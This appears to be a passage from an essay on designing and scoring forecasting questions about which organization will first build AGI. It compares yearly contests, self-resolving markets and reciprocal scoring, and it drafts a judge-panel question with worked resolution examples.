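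The obvious chain of questions is to ask forecasters each year which laboratory, if any, will build AGI before January. This does little to reward them for choosing the right laboratory. Suppose two forecasters both put 90% on "nobody this year", but one gives Alphabet 8% and OpenAI 2%, while the other does the reverse. If nobody builds AGI, they get the same score. After five such years, the scores would measure how well forecasters predicted timing, but not how well they understood the competition.

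A better chain of questions has a winner every year. For example, forecasters could predict which laboratory's system an outside evaluator will rank first on a fixed set of remote jobs. These contests are useful only if the result would change the long-range forecast. Suppose a laboratory has a 26% chance of building AGI first and an even chance of winning this year's contest. If winning would raise the 26% to 36% and losing would lower it to 16%, the contest is informative. If the figures would be 27% and 25%, forecasters would be putting their effort into a nearly irrelevant question.

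Metaculus asks about this with conditional pairs, in which people forecast a yes/no question twice, once assuming that another question resolves Yes and once assuming that it resolves No. But those forecasts might not be scored any sooner. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest asking top forecasters to predict one another's judgments of how much a question would reveal.

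The yearly questions also have to be uncertain. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent that screens questions is told to favour those whose answer is far from certain and for which more research should change the forecast. The 2025 question about AGI claims was not very uncertain, since even an early copy of its Metaculus page showed a probability of only 5%, with 355 forecasters.

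#### Scoring against later forecasts

The other solution is to score people on how well they predict what well-informed forecasters will later believe. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), question 4815, asked when top forecasters would expect AGI as of that date. It opened on 15 July 2020 and resolved less than two years later to June 2030. Its 81 forecasters gave a median of May 2035, and the middle half of their forecast ran from May 2031 to October 2040, so the answer was earlier than they thought likely.

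The forecasters got a result quickly, but it didn't show whether they were right about AGI. If AGI arrives in May 2035, their median forecast will have been exactly right, and the answer used to score them will have been five years too early.

The same method would work for first-builder questions. Participants could predict, for each laboratory, the probability of building AGI first that ten named forecasters will give it at the end of 2027. Unlike a yearly contest, this covers everything that might affect the outcome, including money, staff and secret projects. But a participant who believes Alphabet has a 50% chance, and expects the ten forecasters to say 35%, will score best by entering 35%. The method rewards her for being right early only if the ten forecasters come to agree with her by then.

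The later forecast also has to be hard to manipulate. Using the community prediction on question 39058 would be risky because about ten people could shift it. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that may stop at random after any forecast. With a 5% chance of stopping after each one, it would last for 20 forecasts on average. The market scores most participants on how far they moved the forecast toward the final one, so anyone who repeats the previous number earns nothing. The last few participants get a flat fee.

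Nobody knows in advance whose forecast will be final, and the last forecaster has seen all the earlier ones. Srinivasan and his co-authors prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that each person's information is independent of everybody else's once the true answer is fixed, which poorly describes forecasters who read the same newsletters about AI.

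#### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring divides skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median, so it doesn't require waiting for a later forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without communicating. If all the forecasters expect the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

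Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested reciprocal scoring on short-term questions about subjects such as COVID-19, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The outcome group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, the reciprocal group competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the control group had no reward for accuracy. Median scores on a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The first two were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome group.

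This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the reciprocal group was predicting forecasts that were themselves tied to the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment differs from true reciprocal scoring, in which two groups predict each other. On a question about AGI, neither group could be scored on real outcomes for years.

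Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, whether or not the agreed answer is true. If everyone enters Metaculus' 33.1% for Alphabet without doing any research, everyone gets a perfect score, and anyone who researches the question and enters 20% does worse. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that low-effort answers can be stable in this way. They show that, in a simple model, the problem disappears if everyone knows at least one forecaster will always work hard and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. People who study the AGI race closely don't seem to reach the same answer.

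Private information is another problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from knowing something the other group doesn't. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. That may be true of an article in an uncommon language, but if the fact is an unreleased model's performance and each person has a 0.1% chance of learning it, all 50 will miss it 95% of the time.

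Yearly contests work better for anything an outsider can measure, because facts settle them. Scoring forecasts against later forecasts is useful for everything else, as long as part of the reward still depends on who eventually builds AGI.

### A model question

The following draft combines a fixed list of jobs with a panel of judges. The author would attach the list and the judges' names before the question opened.

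> **Which organization will first demonstrate an AI system that can do most remote jobs?** The possible answers are Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, a government, another organization, "tie" and "nobody by the deadline". One version of the system must be able to do at least 45 of the 50 remote jobs on the attached list as well as a median professional, without human help. The seven judges named below accept a system by at least five votes. None of them may work for or own shares in a likely winner. They meet every January and July, and whenever two of them ask, and the platform replaces anyone who leaves. A system's date is the day the judges or the public could first test the accepted version. Credit goes to the organization that decided when to start and stop that version's final training, whoever owns or funds it. A company named above remains a separate answer if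 another company buys it. The question resolves 270 days after the first acceptance, and the accepted system with the earliest date wins. If a system under a different answer has a date within 14 days of that date, the answer is "tie". Only systems dated before 1 January 2036 (UTC) count. If the judges have accepted none of these by 31 July 2036, the answer is "nobody by the deadline".

On Metaculus only administrators can resolve questions, so they would have to agree in advance to follow the judges' votes.

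Suppose a government finishes a qualifying system in March 2031 and uses it in secret. Anthropic lets the judges test its system that November, and they accept it in January 2032. The question resolves to Anthropic in October. The answer stays Anthropic even if the government reveals its system in February 2032 with records proving when it was finished. This result fits the word "demonstrate" in the title, but it gives the wrong answer to anyone who wants to know who built such a system first. A companion question could ask whether the judges will conclude by 2040 that another organization had one earlier.

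Suppose OpenAI opens its system to the public on 3 March 2030 and Alphabet does the same on 10 March. The judges accept OpenAI's system in July but want more evidence about Alphabet's, which they accept the following January. The 270-day wait leaves time for the second decision, so the question resolves as a tie. If the releases had been 15 days apart, OpenAI would have won outright. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but forecasters would know this one in advance.

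A claim that the judges first reject can still win. Suppose Meta announces in May 2029 that it has built AGI and releases the system. Two judges call a meeting, but only four of the seven vote to accept the claim, so the question stays open. Anthropic releases a system in September, and the judges accept it in January 2030. By July, months of public use have persuaded a fifth judge that Meta's unchanged system qualified from the start. Meta wins because its system came out in May 2029, before Anthropic's. If the fifth judge had taken until January 2031, the question would already have resolved to Anthropic.

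The draft's largest gap is that it doesn't specify how much change makes a new version of a system. Companies change their models and the surrounding software all the time. If, in that case, Meta had updated its system in December 2029 and the judges had accepted only the updated version, Meta's date would be December and Anthropic would win.

The draft also doesn't specify how much access would count as enough to test a system. A short demonstration to one judge probably shouldn't count, but a week of supervised access for all seven might.

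If a startup finishes training another company's open-weight model, the credit rule gives the startup all the credit, even for a single week of training. This settles who wins, though many people would think the answer unfair.

The draft also does not provide for the cost of testing. To compare a system with professionals on 20 day-long assignments in each of the 50 jobs, someone would have to pay for 1,000 working days of professional work, or about four years of one person's time, plus the grading. If no one paid for that, the judges would have to rely largely on the companies' own tests.
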